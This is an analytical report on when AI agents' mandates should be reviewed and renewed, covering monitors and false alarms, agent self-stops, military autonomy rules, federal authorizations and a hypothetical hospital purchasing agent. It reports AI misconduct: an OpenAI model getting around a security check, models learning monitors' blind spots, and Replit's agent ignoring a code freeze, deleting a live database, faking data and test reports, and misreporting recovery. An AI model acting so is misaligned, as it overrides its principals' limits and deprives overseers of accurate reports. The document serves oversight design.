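*Invented monitors, each reading 100,000 sessions of which 100 are harmful.*

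Catching every harmful session hardly changes the share of alerts that are right, while cutting false alarms tenfold raises it to about a third. In practice, a less sensitive monitor usually raises fewer false alarms but misses more harmful sessions. Moving from the first row to the last spares people about 1,500 interruptions and lets through 15 more harmful sessions. This is worthwhile only if a missed harmful session does less harm than about 100 needless interruptions.

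OpenAI faces this choice too. It says the first version of its safeguards was deliberately conservative, and that it has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions without weakening the safeguards. That is possible if the monitor has improved, but nobody outside the company can tell whether it has without figures for both unnecessary interruptions and actions the monitor should have stopped but didn't.

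The replays can't supply the missing false-alarm rate, because OpenAI chose situations in which the model had already misbehaved. This is a sensible way to look for misses, but it reveals little about how often the monitor would interrupt harmless work. If half the sessions in a test are harmful, about 98 per cent of the alerts from the monitor in the first row are right, but in ordinary use only 5 per cent would be.

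Long runs make false alarms more likely. Suppose the monitor checks a session every hour, and each check of harmless work has a 2 per cent chance of raising an alarm, independently of the others. The chance of at least one false alarm is 38 per cent after a day and 97 per cent after a week. A false-alarm rate that looks low for a ten-minute task would therefore interrupt nearly every week-long one.

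In the first example, users see about 21 false alarms for every real one, which makes approval fatigue likely. If users wrongly let half of the correctly flagged sessions continue, the monitor and users together stop only 47.5 per cent of harmful sessions. A pause that blocked only new contracts and irreversible steps, while routine work continued, would make false alarms less annoying, and users might take alarms more seriously.

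### When the agent stops itself

An agent can also stop without any outside trigger. Anthropic measured this across 500,000 interactive sessions of Claude Code, its programming agent. Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and the gap grew as tasks became harder. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked more than twice as often as on the simplest.

Most of these stops were about how to do the work. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns (stretches of work between one stop and the next), Claude most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of cases). It stopped to gather test results or diagnostic information in 21 per cent of cases, to clarify a vague request in 13 per cent and to ask for passwords or access in 12 per cent. Only 11 per cent of stops were to get approval before acting, the reason closest to what a renewal requires.

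In a separate sample of interruptions, 32 per cent were to supply missing technical context or a correction, 17 per cent were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 5 per cent were because users changed their request. The last group is closest to the hospital's problem because it can include people who realised their original request was wrong.

These figures come from short stretches of work with a person close by. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and the longest one in a thousand lasted about 45 minutes. New users interrupted about 5 per cent of turns and more experienced users about 9 per cent. A purchasing director who checks in once a quarter has far fewer chances to interrupt. Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features may affect how often it stops. Claude sorted the reasons itself, so the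 percentages for each reason are approximate.

An agent's own stops and outside triggers tend to catch different problems. An agent may discover that an instruction is ambiguous when trying to follow it, which an outside monitor could easily miss. But an agent that stops when it is unsure may continue when it is confident but mistaken. The OpenAI model wrote that it was getting around a security check and kept going. Anthropic therefore presents an agent's own stops as an addition to permission systems and human oversight.

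Combining an agent's own stops with an outside monitor helps less if both fail in the same sessions. Suppose an agent stops itself in 80 per cent of harmful sessions and the monitor catches 95 per cent. If their failures are unrelated, 1 harmful session in 100 gets past both. But the sessions the agent doesn't stop may include those where it is trying hardest to get past controls, and OpenAI warns that a capable model can learn an approval system's blind spots. If the monitor catches only half of the sessions the agent doesn't stop, 10 harmful sessions in 100 get through.

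### Limits of time and place in weapons

Some outside triggers don't require judging an agent's intentions. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) contains one for weapons with autonomous functions, including those that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Such a weapon should complete an engagement within a time and area consistent with its commander's and operator's intentions. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing.

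Strictly speaking, this rule governs preparation, requiring testing, training and doctrine to give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will behave this way. Scharre (2023), of the think tank CNAS, notes that the previous version used "ensure" and considers the new wording softer. He adds that the old rule limited only time, while the new one also limits area and leaves room for other constraints.

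Another change in wording looks stricter. The Department of Defense previously expected a weapon to "seek" further human input, and now requires it to "obtain" that input. Taken literally, the earlier wording let a weapon continue if its request went unanswered, and the new wording does not. Human Rights Watch (2023) observes that the new definition of an autonomous weapon drops the word "human" before "operator", but the department still defines an operator as a person, so another machine's approval would not be enough.

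The limit covers a single engagement, not the weapon's whole period of service. A comparable rule for the hospital might give the agent 14 days for each supplier negotiation, after which it must drop the negotiation or ask a human buyer. The directive doesn't apply to a purchasing agent or to OpenAI's model, because it excludes cyber capabilities and systems that aren't weapons.

Time and place are fairly easy to check, but an approval can become outdated while both limits are still met. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation of enemy tanks that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The drones may still be in the right area, but the formation the commander approved as a target no longer exists.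 It is unclear whether the drones should have authority to hunt the tanks one by one. A commander who wanted them to request approval first would also need to make the formation's break-up a trigger.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) dates the order to 5 June and gives its purpose as keeping pace with rapidly changing capabilities. The 90 days ended in early September, but the department does not appear to have published a new text by early December. The 2023 wording probably still applies, because the directive, unlike a mandate that lapses, stays in force when a review is late.

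## When the system has changed: US federal authorizations to operate

A change in the agent can trigger a renewal, and US federal agencies have long had to decide when a changed computer system needs a fresh approval. Before an agency uses a system, a senior manager called the authorizing official must sign an authorization to operate. *Supplemental Guidance on Ongoing Authorization*, which Dempsey, Ross and Stine (2014) wrote for NIST, the US standards institute, explains that the official reviews the system's security, decides whether the risk of running it is acceptable and, if so, explicitly accepts that risk.

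The official normally relies on three documents. A security plan describes the protections the system should have, an assessor's report gives the results of testing them, and a plan of action and milestones lists the unfixed weaknesses. The official therefore signs knowing that the system has faults. A similar list might have helped the hospital group, because a director who has to write down what a mandate leaves unprotected may think of the store room. But she can only list weaknesses that someone has noticed.

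### From a termination date to a review frequency

Agencies used to reauthorize each system every three years. Under a NIST rule that the security company Tenable reproduces, a continuous monitoring programme can satisfy the three-year requirement without a separate reauthorization. The White House budget office, OMB, tells agencies in its 2016 Circular A-130 to reauthorize systems as needed, on a schedule or after an event, depending on how much risk they will tolerate. It also requires them to move eligible systems to what it calls ongoing authorization.

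Dempsey and colleagues set two conditions for this. The official must already have authorized the system after a review that assessed every protection from scratch, and the agency must be monitoring all of those protections. The official then receives up-to-date information at agreed intervals and decides each time whether the risk is still acceptable. For systems whose failure could do serious harm, someone with no stake in the system must produce or analyse the information, so the official doesn't depend on reports from the people who run it.

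An event that pushes the risk above the agreed level can still lead to a reauthorization. The official may order a full new review or one limited to what the event affected. If a hospital group's agent gained access to the payment system, for example, the director could review only the part of its mandate that covers paying suppliers.

NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-37 Revision 2, 2018) replaced the 2014 guidance and kept ongoing authorization. Rise8's *Ongoing Authorization*, which quotes the revision, recommends specifying a review frequency instead of a termination date. If the official does nothing, a termination date ends the approval, but a review frequency only sets when the official should look, so an overdue review presumably leaves the system running. Agencies get more current information, but approvals no longer lapse by default.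 That may be sensible for a payroll system, where a sudden stop would cause trouble. The hospital group has arranged two weeks of routine orders to cover a halt, so it could have frequent reviews and still keep the termination date.

### FedRAMP's move to continuous evidence

FedRAMP is the programme that vets commercial cloud services for federal use. According to FedTech's *FedRAMP 20x Is Live. Now What?* (2026), a provider using the older route had to assemble hundreds or thousands of pages of documentation, hire an outside assessor and find an agency to sponsor it. FedRAMP launched a replacement called 20x in March 2025. About ten providers tried it in the first pilot, and FedRAMP found that they could replace the yearly assessment with a security report that was always available and updated in near real time.

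MeriTalk's *FedRAMP Finalizes 2026 Cloud Authorization Rules* (2026) dates the final rules to 25 June 2026. FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x widely available to cloud services* (2026) reports that providers must update their evidence automatically as their systems change. For providers still on the older route, the rules retire the security plan and the list of unfixed weaknesses, according to Mondaq's *Time For A Change* (2026). The rules become mandatory on 1 January 2027. Services that don't comply by the time the grace periods end on 1 February 2028 will lose their certification, and approvals under the older route are due to end by 31 December 2028.

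Automatic updates keep the paperwork current, but someone still has to read it. FedTech reported in May 2026 that most federal agencies had not yet reviewed a 20x package and that many weren't sure what to do with one. An agency could have evidence from this morning and still rely on a year-old decision. A screen showing the hospital agent's latest model, tools and instructions would have the same limitation unless the director had to make a decision after looking at it.

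### What auditors found at the State Department

Requiring an approval also achieves little if an agency can run systems without one. In 2017 the State Department's inspector general reported, in a *Management Assistance Report*, that the department's process for authorizing and tracking its systems needed improvement. Six years later the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, examined the department. Jennifer Franks of GAO told Federal News Network that only 44 per cent of the department's 494 information systems had an authorization to operate, which leaves about 277 without one. Dark Reading's *Cybersecurity Gaps Plague US State Department, GAO Report Warns* adds that the department had not yet set up department-wide continuous monitoring, which was supposed to make ongoing authorization safe.

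GAO recommended that the department ensure its systems had valid authorizations, and the department agreed. In January 2026, GAO's *Chief Information Officer Open Recommendations* (2026) still listed 95 open recommendations for the department's chief information officer, two of them priorities. According to Executive Gov, one of those two was to make sure that all the department's IT systems have an authorization.

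The 44 per cent figure doesn't separate systems that were never approved from those whose approval had expired. It also doesn't measure the quality of existing approvals, since an approval counts the same whether or not the official read the documents. It does suggest that the lack of a current approval did not usually stop a system from running.

### A purchasing agent that lost its supplier check

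An agent's credentials can stay valid after the reasons for granting them no longer hold. Claudia Koon Ghee Wee, an independent researcher in Sydney, gives an example much like the hospital's. A business lets an agent place orders of up to £50,000 each with approved suppliers. At first the agent checks a live register before each order. An update meant to reduce delays then makes it rely on the approval status it stored when each supplier joined. The change passes technical review. Months later a supplier fails a background check and comes off the register, but the agent still sends it an order for £40,000.

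The order is within the limit and comes from the right account. But the business had set that limit for an agent that checked the register, and nobody responsible for the budget had decided that the agent could order without checking it. Wee cites a related warning from six national cyber security agencies. In their example, a business assesses a procurement agent's broad powers only at deployment, and an attacker later exploits those powers through a tool that had seemed low-risk.

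Wee distinguishes a release review from a mandate review. In a release review, engineers decide whether an update is fit to use, often by comparing it with the previous version. In a mandate review, someone decides how much freedom the business wants to give the system. Different people usually carry out the two reviews. If only the release review takes place, small changes can add up. Suppose the hospital's engineers accept any update that orders up to 3 per cent less saline than the version before it. After ten cuts of 3 per cent, the agent would order 26 per cent less than the version the director approved. If the engineers instead compared each update with the approved version, they would reject the second cut.

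To keep that comparison possible, Wee proposes a dated mandate record. It lists the system's purpose, the limits on its discretion, the safeguards that support those limits and the kinds of change the business already expects. It also names the version the business approved and a mandate owner, usually the budget holder. Any change that affects a listed safeguard must go to the owner before release. Businesses that follow ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, can add this step to their existing change procedures.

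In Wee's example, the record would have brought the update to the budget holder months before the disputed order, if someone had listed the live check as a safeguard. The record would have helped less with the hospital's reserve stock, which the director probably would not have listed.

A business must also be able to tell which approval covered a particular order. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes signed receipts that tie each action to the exact permission, owner's rules and site rules in force at the time. The design lets a long-running agent keep a standing permission while its rules change. The receipt identifies versions of the rules, but it would also need to identify the version of the agent to settle a dispute like the one over the £40,000 order.

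### Which changes an approval can survive

A mandate record needs a way to sort changes. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, offer six categories of change that can make a grant of authority outdated. They consider agents that save lessons from their work, acquire tools and hand tasks to other agents, often during a single grant.

| Kind of change | Example in the hospital | Why the approval may no longer fit |
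|---|---|---|
| Control state | The software supplier replaces the model | The agent may make different choices with the same powers |
| Capability | The agent gains access to the payment system | It can do things that nobody assessed |
| Delegation | It gives price negotiations to a sub-agent | The sub-agent may use powers that nobody meant it to have |
| Task phase | It moves from comparing quotes to signing contracts | Mistakes become harder to undo |
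| Trust context | It saves text from a supplier's email as a standing instruction | An outsider can influence later orders |
| Enforcement | An update removes the live supplier check | A protection behind the approval has gone |

*Zhang and Zhang's six kinds of change, with hospital examples.*

The task phase can change while the agent's model, memory and tools stay the same, so a business that only watches for software updates would miss the change.

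Zhang and Zhang then set two boundaries when the principal grants authority. The *transition envelope* lists the kinds of change that the grant can survive. If any other kind of change occurs, a monitor outside the agent's control suspends the grant before the next protected action, however small that action is. The *effect ceiling* covers every effect the agent may cause under the grant, and only a new grant from the user can raise it.

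The agent's active authority can change within the ceiling, *B*. When the system proposes a set of powers, the monitor allows only those that are also in *B*. Suppose the hospital's agent starts with a limit of £10,000 an order and has a ceiling of £50,000. The system can lower the active limit at any time and can raise it to £50,000 if the agent meets agreed conditions. If the system proposes £60,000, the agent still gets only £50,000.

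Zhang and Zhang prove that an agent can't exceed the ceiling however much it changes. Each action's real effects must fall within the effects it requested, the requested effects within the agent's active authority, and that authority within the ceiling. The proof assumes that the monitor observes every protected action and has a correct upper limit on what each one could do, so it doesn't hold if a tool does more than its request declares.

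Zhang and Zhang are wary of letting good performance earn more authority. An agent may be able to produce the evidence itself, such as by passing its own tests, and an attacker who controlled the agent could then raise its authority to the ceiling. To keep it below the ceiling, the principal must require evidence that the agent can't produce, such as a person's signature or an independent evaluation. The problem can also arise without an attacker. The hospital's agent looks successful partly because it stopped replacing expired stock, so a rule that rewarded savings with a higher limit would give it more freedom as the store room emptied. Zhang and Zhang also note that agents tend to keep authority once they have earned it, and suggest removing powers that an agent hasn't used for some time.

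The paper includes no experiments. It proposes measuring how often an old grant stays in force after a change, how often the changed agent causes effects outside the original set, how often a harmless change suspends the grant, and how often users must reauthorize. Until someone measures these, it is hard to know whether a useful envelope would stop an agent once a year or several times a day.

In Wee's case, the envelope would suspend the agent only if somebody recorded the update as the loss of a safeguard, but the update's developers saw it as a way to save time. The ceiling could also protect against the error if it allowed orders only to suppliers currently on the register and the monitor checked the register directly. A ceiling that only capped each order at £50,000 would let the £40,000 order through.

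Suppose the engineers then restore the old version, with its live check. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, require a new authorization decision even if the restored software is identical, and the agent's past spending still counts against its budget. Otherwise an agent that had used up its budget could get it back by returning to last month's version. When one version replaces another, their system shuts out the old version and activates the new one in a single step, so they can't both place orders at once. Both implementations of their prototype gave the expected answer in all 32 registered cases, but those tests don't cover effects that bypass the system's checks.

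### When the world changes and the agent does not

An approval can also depend on conditions outside the agent. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, the proposal that numbers each version of an agent's authority, treats the validity of evidence and its current relevance as separate questions. Suppose a firm tests a trading agent in calm markets and allows it to trade alone. If markets then become volatile, the test results are still genuine, but they are weak evidence of how the agent will behave now. The system would reduce the agent's authority, perhaps by lowering its trading limits, requiring human approval or limiting it to recommendations. New evidence could restore the authority, up to the ceiling the principal set.

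For the hospital, the equivalent might be testing the agent in a year when suppliers delivered within two days. If deliveries began to take ten days, the agent could fall back to placing only routine orders until someone had reassessed it. The proposal's tests used a trading set-up with a simulated broker, and included cutting and restoring authority and rejecting orders approved under an earlier version. They show that the software can follow such rules in one field, but not that a hospital would know which conditions its evidence depended on. The system can react only to conditions that someone has connected to the agent's authority.

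Agency law has a broader rule that doesn't need such a list. Wee points to section 3.09 of the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US law on people who act for others. Under that section, an agent loses its actual authority once changed circumstances should make it realise that the principal would not want it to keep acting, even if nobody has revoked that authority. For example, a human buyer who learned that the only factory making a catheter had shut should not assume that January's instructions about that catheter still stood.

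The rule doesn't apply directly to AI agents. Wee cites the legal scholar Deborah DeMott, who regards such a system as its user's instrument, not as an agent in the legal sense. If software followed the rule, the agent would also have to notice that something had changed and judge what the principal would want. A mistaken judgement of this kind at least leads to a pause for confirmation, whereas an agent that wrongly inferred wider authority might spend money nobody had agreed to spend. The rule wouldn't have saved the reserve stock, because no change in circumstances caused that mistake.

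A business may still be bound by orders its agent places after the business has ended the agent's authority. Under section 3.11 of the Restatement, *apparent authority*, the authority an outsider can reasonably believe an agent has, can continue after actual authority ends. Wee says the same is true in English law. A supplier that sees the usual account and ordering system may therefore be able to hold the business to an order the agent should not have placed. In the £40,000 case, the supplier would have a weak claim if it knew that orders required registration and that it was not on the register. Wee recommends that a business agree with its suppliers in advance how it will notify them when it narrows an agent's mandate.

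### Whether anyone can re-approve every update

Developers update software constantly, so requiring a fresh mandate for every update would be expensive, and people would soon stop taking the rule seriously. Wee accepts that a security patch, or a new model that passes the same tests, may leave the mandate intact. Zhang and Zhang likewise point out that tying an approval to an agent's exact state would detect every change but reject many harmless ones. Tying it only to the agent's list of tools would reject fewer harmless changes but miss changes in memory, instructions and task phase.

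Wee describes a compromise in Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act. A high-risk AI system that has passed its required assessment needs another after a substantial modification. For a system that continues to learn, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. The article covers compliance with product rules, not whether a business still wants an agent to spend its money, but a principal could approve expected changes in the same way. The hospital's director might agree in January to security patches and to new models that pass a fixed set of tests, but require a review before the agent gains a payment tool or loses a supplier check.

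Suppose the hospital's agent receives 100 updates a year and a mandate review costs £200. Reviewing every update would cost £20,000. If an engineer sorts the updates at £10 each and sends six to the director for review, the total is £2,200. The group saves £17,800, but it could lose that in 18 days if the engineer wrongly clears a change that does £1,000 of harm a day. Reviewing every update would avoid this loss only if the director, reviewing about two a week, noticed the problem. Sorting is probably the better policy, with scheduled reviews at the intervals discussed earlier to catch some of its mistakes.

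Tests can make the sorting more reliable if each one checks a safeguard in the mandate record. To test the live supplier check, engineers could remove a dummy supplier from a copy of the register and give the agent a reason to order from it. An agent using stored approvals would place the order and fail the test. The test is easy to repeat for every update, and it works even if developers describe the change as a speed improvement.

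Testing also helps with changes that nobody announces. When OpenAI unintentionally shortened a model's thinking time in January 2026, a customer would have had no change request to send to a mandate owner. A business that depends on another company's model therefore has to run its tests on a schedule as well as after each update it knows about.

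## What a report must show: the Replit database deletion

Regular tests can show a director whether her agent's safeguards still work. Before she renews its mandate, she also needs to know what it has done. Asking the agent is the quickest way to find out, but its answer may be false. In July 2025, an AI programming agent sold by the company Replit deleted a customer's database, then gave a partly false answer when he questioned it.

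### The deletion

Replit's agent writes software that users describe in ordinary language and puts it online. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, an online community for software entrepreneurs, was using it to build an application around a database of executives and companies. SaaStr says the work took more than 100 hours over nine days. According to The Stack, the agent ran on two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

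The agent's reports had already caused Lemkin trouble. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* quotes his complaint that the agent spent a whole day covering up faults with fake data and reports, and gave false accounts of its tests. AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), a copy of a Register article, adds that the agent filled a database with 4,000 fictional people.

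Lemkin then declared a freeze, and the agent's instructions forbade any more changes without explicit permission. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduces messages in which the agent admitted running a database command anyway. The command wiped the live data. SaaStr explains that the test and live versions of the application shared one database, which Lemkin had not realised.

The freeze withdrew the agent's authority but left its access in place. *Authorization you build*, a UT Austin lecture, likewise explains that the freeze was an instruction the model could ignore, while the agent's credentials for the live database still worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on 20 July that the agent had deleted live data and called this unacceptable. He announced that Replit would separate test databases from live ones and add a planning-only mode. NDTV reports that he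 also promised a refund and an investigation.

### What the agent wrote and what other evidence showed

Most of what the public knows about the session comes from the agent's messages, which Lemkin posted as screenshots. The Stack notes that he did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. Some of the agent's statements can still be compared with other evidence.

| The agent's statement | Other evidence |
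|---|---|
| It deleted the live database without permission | Masad confirmed the deletion |
| It "panicked" when its queries returned nothing | Only the agent's own text |
| It destroyed records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies | SaaStr gives the same figures |
| It destroyed months of work | Lemkin was on the ninth day of the project, though the contacts may have taken longer to collect |
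| Nobody could restore the database, because every version was gone | Lemkin tried the restore function and it worked |

*The Replit agent's account of the deletion, compared with other evidence.*

The agent's admission of fault was largely true, and it may have made the rest of its account more believable. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent also wrote an apology at Lemkin's request, and that Lemkin said the apology contained lies or half-truths. The explanation about panic is the least useful line in the table for a reviewer, because it describes a state of mind that no log could confirm and doesn't help anyone decide what to do next.

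The agent's claim about recovery could have done the most damage, because Lemkin at first believed it. According to The Stack, Replit's introductory guide already explained that a rollback, which returns an application to an earlier saved state, also reverses database changes. Neon, which supplies Replit's databases, had also described saved versions that held both code and data. Lemkin called the claim a lie. Masad said the agent had lacked access to the right internal documents, which suggests it was guessing confidently. Either way, checking the guide or trying a rollback would have shown whether the claim was true. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that he would now challenge such a claim.

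Published accounts differ on who recovered the data. Fortune credits Lemkin, while a Fast Company article quoted in the university blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit.

Replit's current recovery rules also affect how often an agent should be reviewed. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, customers can restore a live database to any point in the past 7 days on one plan and the past 28 days on two others. If a customer reviews the agent every 30 days and it deletes something the day after a review, the next review comes 29 days later, too late to restore the data on any of these plans. Reviews need to be closer together than the shortest period in which someone can still undo the damage, whatever interval the earlier cost formula gives.

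### How truthfully agents report their own work

The UT Austin lecture teaches students that an agent's own report is not evidence. But a purchasing director can't check every sentence of a report, so it helps to know how often such reports are wrong.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document that accompanied the model, gives one estimate of how often answers misrepresented what the model had done or how it had reasoned. In a sample representative of ordinary ChatGPT conversations, the rate was 2.1 per cent for GPT-5's reasoning version and 4.8 per cent for an earlier model, o3. At the lower rate, an agent that reported daily would misrepresent something in about two reports per 90-day quarter. However, long purchasing work differs from ordinary chat, and OpenAI was measuring its own product.

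OpenAI has also tried training a model to admit its faults. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), its researchers had a version of GPT-5 write a confession after each answer, stating whether it had followed its instructions. They rewarded the confession only for honesty, so admitting a fault did not reduce the reward for the original answer. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to admit it in an average of 4.4 per cent of cases.

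That figure is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so the share of misbehaviour that went unreported is higher. If a model misbehaved in 200 cases out of 1,000 and hid 44 of them, 22 per cent of its misbehaviour would go unreported. Both OpenAI results are for 2025 models, and current models may well have different rates.

Confessions would help in a case like Replit's, where the agent had broken a clear instruction, but much less in the hospital case, where the purchasing agent can truthfully report that it has followed its instructions.

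### People who check and still miss the fault

If an agent's self-reports are unreliable, the reviewer can check the work instead. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works by giving 36 people short programming tasks to complete with an AI agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a planted fault that the standard checks did not reveal. The researchers warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions, and participants could also read the code, try their own examples or question the agent.

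The agents fixed the fault in only 28 of 71 such tasks. In 65 of the 71, they did something beyond the compulsory check, but their checks produced evidence that could have exposed the fault in only 35. They misread that evidence in 5 of those 35.

One program was supposed to calculate what a customer owed, but it ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Similarly, if the hospital's director checks 50 orders and finds every price correct, she still won't learn that the agent didn't buy saline, because a sample of orders can't include one that was never placed.

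Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had fixed the fault. They rated it at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where the fault remained. Knowledge of the subject seems to have mattered more than familiarity with AI agents, which made no measurable difference. Beginners in the programming language fixed 17 per cent of the faults and advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. By this measure, someone who knows the store room would help a hospital group's review more than someone who uses AI agents every day.

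Participants also did better after they had seen how their first solutions turned out. They fixed 28 per cent of the faults in the first half of the session and 51 per cent in the second, although practice may explain part of the gain. The overall success rate is specific to these tasks, since participants fixed one fault 75 per cent of the time and another only 8 per cent.

Professional developers take shortcuts that could produce the same result. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, the researchers' own company. Many judged an agent's work by its plan and assumed it had followed the plan. They treated passing tests as proof that the code was right, and they skimmed summaries for anything odd. They tended to trust an agent when it worked in an area they did not know. One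 developer had shipped a feature in a programming language he had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit".

A director at the hospital could take each of these shortcuts. She might assume that the agent is doing what January's mandate described, or treat the savings target as a test the agent has passed. She might glance at a spending chart, which would look fine. If she has never worked on a ward, she might accept the agent's classification of a product as surplus.

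Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these habits as necessary adaptations to having more work than anyone could read in full, which seems fair. Their participants mostly gave agents small tasks, and a year of purchasing would produce even more to read. A renewal report should therefore assume a busy reader who will skim it, and put the evidence most likely to change her decision where she will see it.

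### Two reports on the same quarter

Suppose the hospital's director reviews the mandate at the end of March. The agent sends her this report.

> Since 1 January, 5,400 orders have been placed, none above the £50,000 limit. Spending was £9.0 million, compared with £10.0 million in a normal quarter. Savings are on target at 10 per cent.

Every statement in the first report is true, and a director who checked its figures against the bank ledger would find they matched. She also receives a second report from the warehouse, based on a physical count.

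> The reserve stock was enough for 30 days of normal use on 1 January and 6 days on 31 March. The group has not replaced expired reserve items since January.

The second report reveals a risk and also changes what the savings figure means. Suppose the hospital uses £6 million a year of the items it keeps in reserve, or about £16,400 a day. Replacing the missing 24 days of stock would then cost about £395,000. Nearly two-fifths of the £1 million saving therefore came from running down stock, and the other £605,000 came from cheaper buying. The agent has actually cut the cost of supplies by about 6 per cent, so it is behind its target.

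If the reserve keeps shrinking at the same rate, it will run out in about three weeks. A director who saw only the first report would probably renew the mandate for another quarter, and the store room would be empty for most of that quarter.

An agent that deceived no one would have sent the same report, so the director needs evidence about things the mandate did not mention.

### What the report should contain

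The nine items below follow from these failures. The right-hand column shows where the director can get evidence that the agent does not control.

| Item | Why the director needs it | Independent record |
|---|---|---|
| The goal as the agent understands it | The agent may be pursuing the lowest bill when she wanted the same care for less money | Her own copy of the mandate |
| Work done and not done | Orders that the agent stopped placing don't appear in a list of orders | Purchases of each item compared with last year |
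| Money spent | Spending is one of the few firm limits on the agent | The bank ledger |
| Obligations outstanding | Orders and contracts can bind the group after the mandate lapses | Suppliers' statements and signed contracts |
| Exit cost | Without it, she can't compare stopping with continuing | An estimate by finance staff from the contracts |
| Side effects | Harm may fall outside anything the goal measures | Stock counts, delivery times and complaints from wards |
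| Guesses made where instructions were silent | They show her which instructions are missing | Usually none, though staff can sample the agent's decisions |
| The best case for stopping | The rest of the report may read as an argument for continuing | A version by someone outside the purchasing team |
| What the agent asks for next | She should approve particular powers for a particular term | The system that enforces the mandate |

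*Contents of a report for renewing an agent's mandate.*

The list of guesses is the item most likely to have saved the reserve stock without a visit to the warehouse. If the agent had written that it had no instruction about expired reserve items and had assumed nobody wanted to replace them, the director would have learned what she had forgotten. But the agent can list only the guesses it identifies as guesses, and a model that has never taken winter shortages into account may classify an unused box of saline as waste. Staff can look for unrecognised guesses by picking a few decisions and asking which instruction supports each one.

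Records of side effects have to be chosen differently, because the director can't list harms she hasn't thought of. She can instead list what the purchasing agent is able to change, such as stock levels, the number of suppliers, contract lengths, product quality and delivery times. If she asks for each of these at the start and end of the term, the reserve stock will appear in the report even though nobody was worried about it. The list will be long, so the report could put the largest changes first.

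A record is independent only if the agent can't alter it. The Replit agent could write to the database that held its customer's data, and it filled a database with invented people, so a report drawn from the customer's database would have been no more reliable than the agent's own account. Warehouse software has a similar weakness if it calculates stock levels from the agent's own orders. In that case somebody has to count the boxes for at least a sample of products.

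For consequential actions, the UT Austin lecture recommends a three-part receipt. Before acting, the system records the intended effect and how to reverse it. When it acts, it records who approved the action and rechecks the conditions the approval relied on. Afterwards, it records what happened. For a contract, the last entry would be the supplier's signed copy, which the group can compare with what the agent said it was about to sign.

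The exit cost should include only what the group would pay if it stopped but not if it renewed the mandate. Suppose ending the agent's unfinished supplier contracts would cost £120,000. That amount counts, but the £395,000 to rebuild the reserve doesn't, because the group has to spend it either way. Adding the two would give £515,000 and make stopping look more than four times as expensive as it is. An agent could make this mistake honestly, which is one reason for finance staff to do the estimate.

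The director can ask the agent for the best case for stopping, which an ordinary progress report doesn't require. The agent may raise a weak objection and then answer it, so the director could also ask a ward manager or the head of stores, who would feel the effects of a bad decision. In March, the head of stores would have immediately thought of a serious reason to stop. If neither person can think of one, that is mild evidence in favour of renewal.

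The final item is a proposal that the director can accept, change or refuse. It should state specific terms, such as 90 more days with the same £50,000 limit and no contracts longer than a year, so that she can shorten the term or remove a power, because a request to continue as before gives her nothing to edit. It should also include a few forecasts, such as next quarter's spending and stock levels, for comparison with the actual figures at the next review.

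Even independent evidence needs some interpretation, because people can see a fault without recognizing it. A director who doesn't know the usual figure may learn little from "Reserve stock: 6 days". The report should also give January's figure, 30 days, and the time a replacement delivery takes. If that is ten days, the director can see that the reserve would run out before a new order arrived.

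### Summaries written by a second AI

A second AI model could read the agent's records and write the report, which would save the director a good deal of time. How useful this is depends mainly on what the second model has access to. If it reads only the agent's account, it can shorten it and spot contradictions, but it cannot discover that a store room is empty.

A summariser can also add mistakes. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, has a summary labelled as AI-generated. The entry describes the data loss as permanent, although the data was recovered. A reader would be left with the same false belief that the agent had given Lemkin.

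Agreement between two models can make people too confident. One developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study gave the same prompt to two agents and trusted the result more if their answers were similar. That is reasonable when the agents make different mistakes. If both receive the same incomplete instruction, or work from the same savings report, their agreement does little to reveal what is missing. Asking the original agent to check its own work is an even weaker test. Some participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study did this, and the researchers warn that it can look like verification without adding an independent judgement.

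It would be better to give the second model the mandate, the bank ledger, the contracts and the warehouse count, and ask it to list what has changed before it sees the agent's report. It can then compare its list with the agent's and mark every difference. In the hospital, the fall in reserve stock would appear on only one list, and the director could start there. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that human oversight is meaningful only if the overseer has an independent view of what the agent is doing. A second model can help provide that view if it links each statement to a record the director can open herself.

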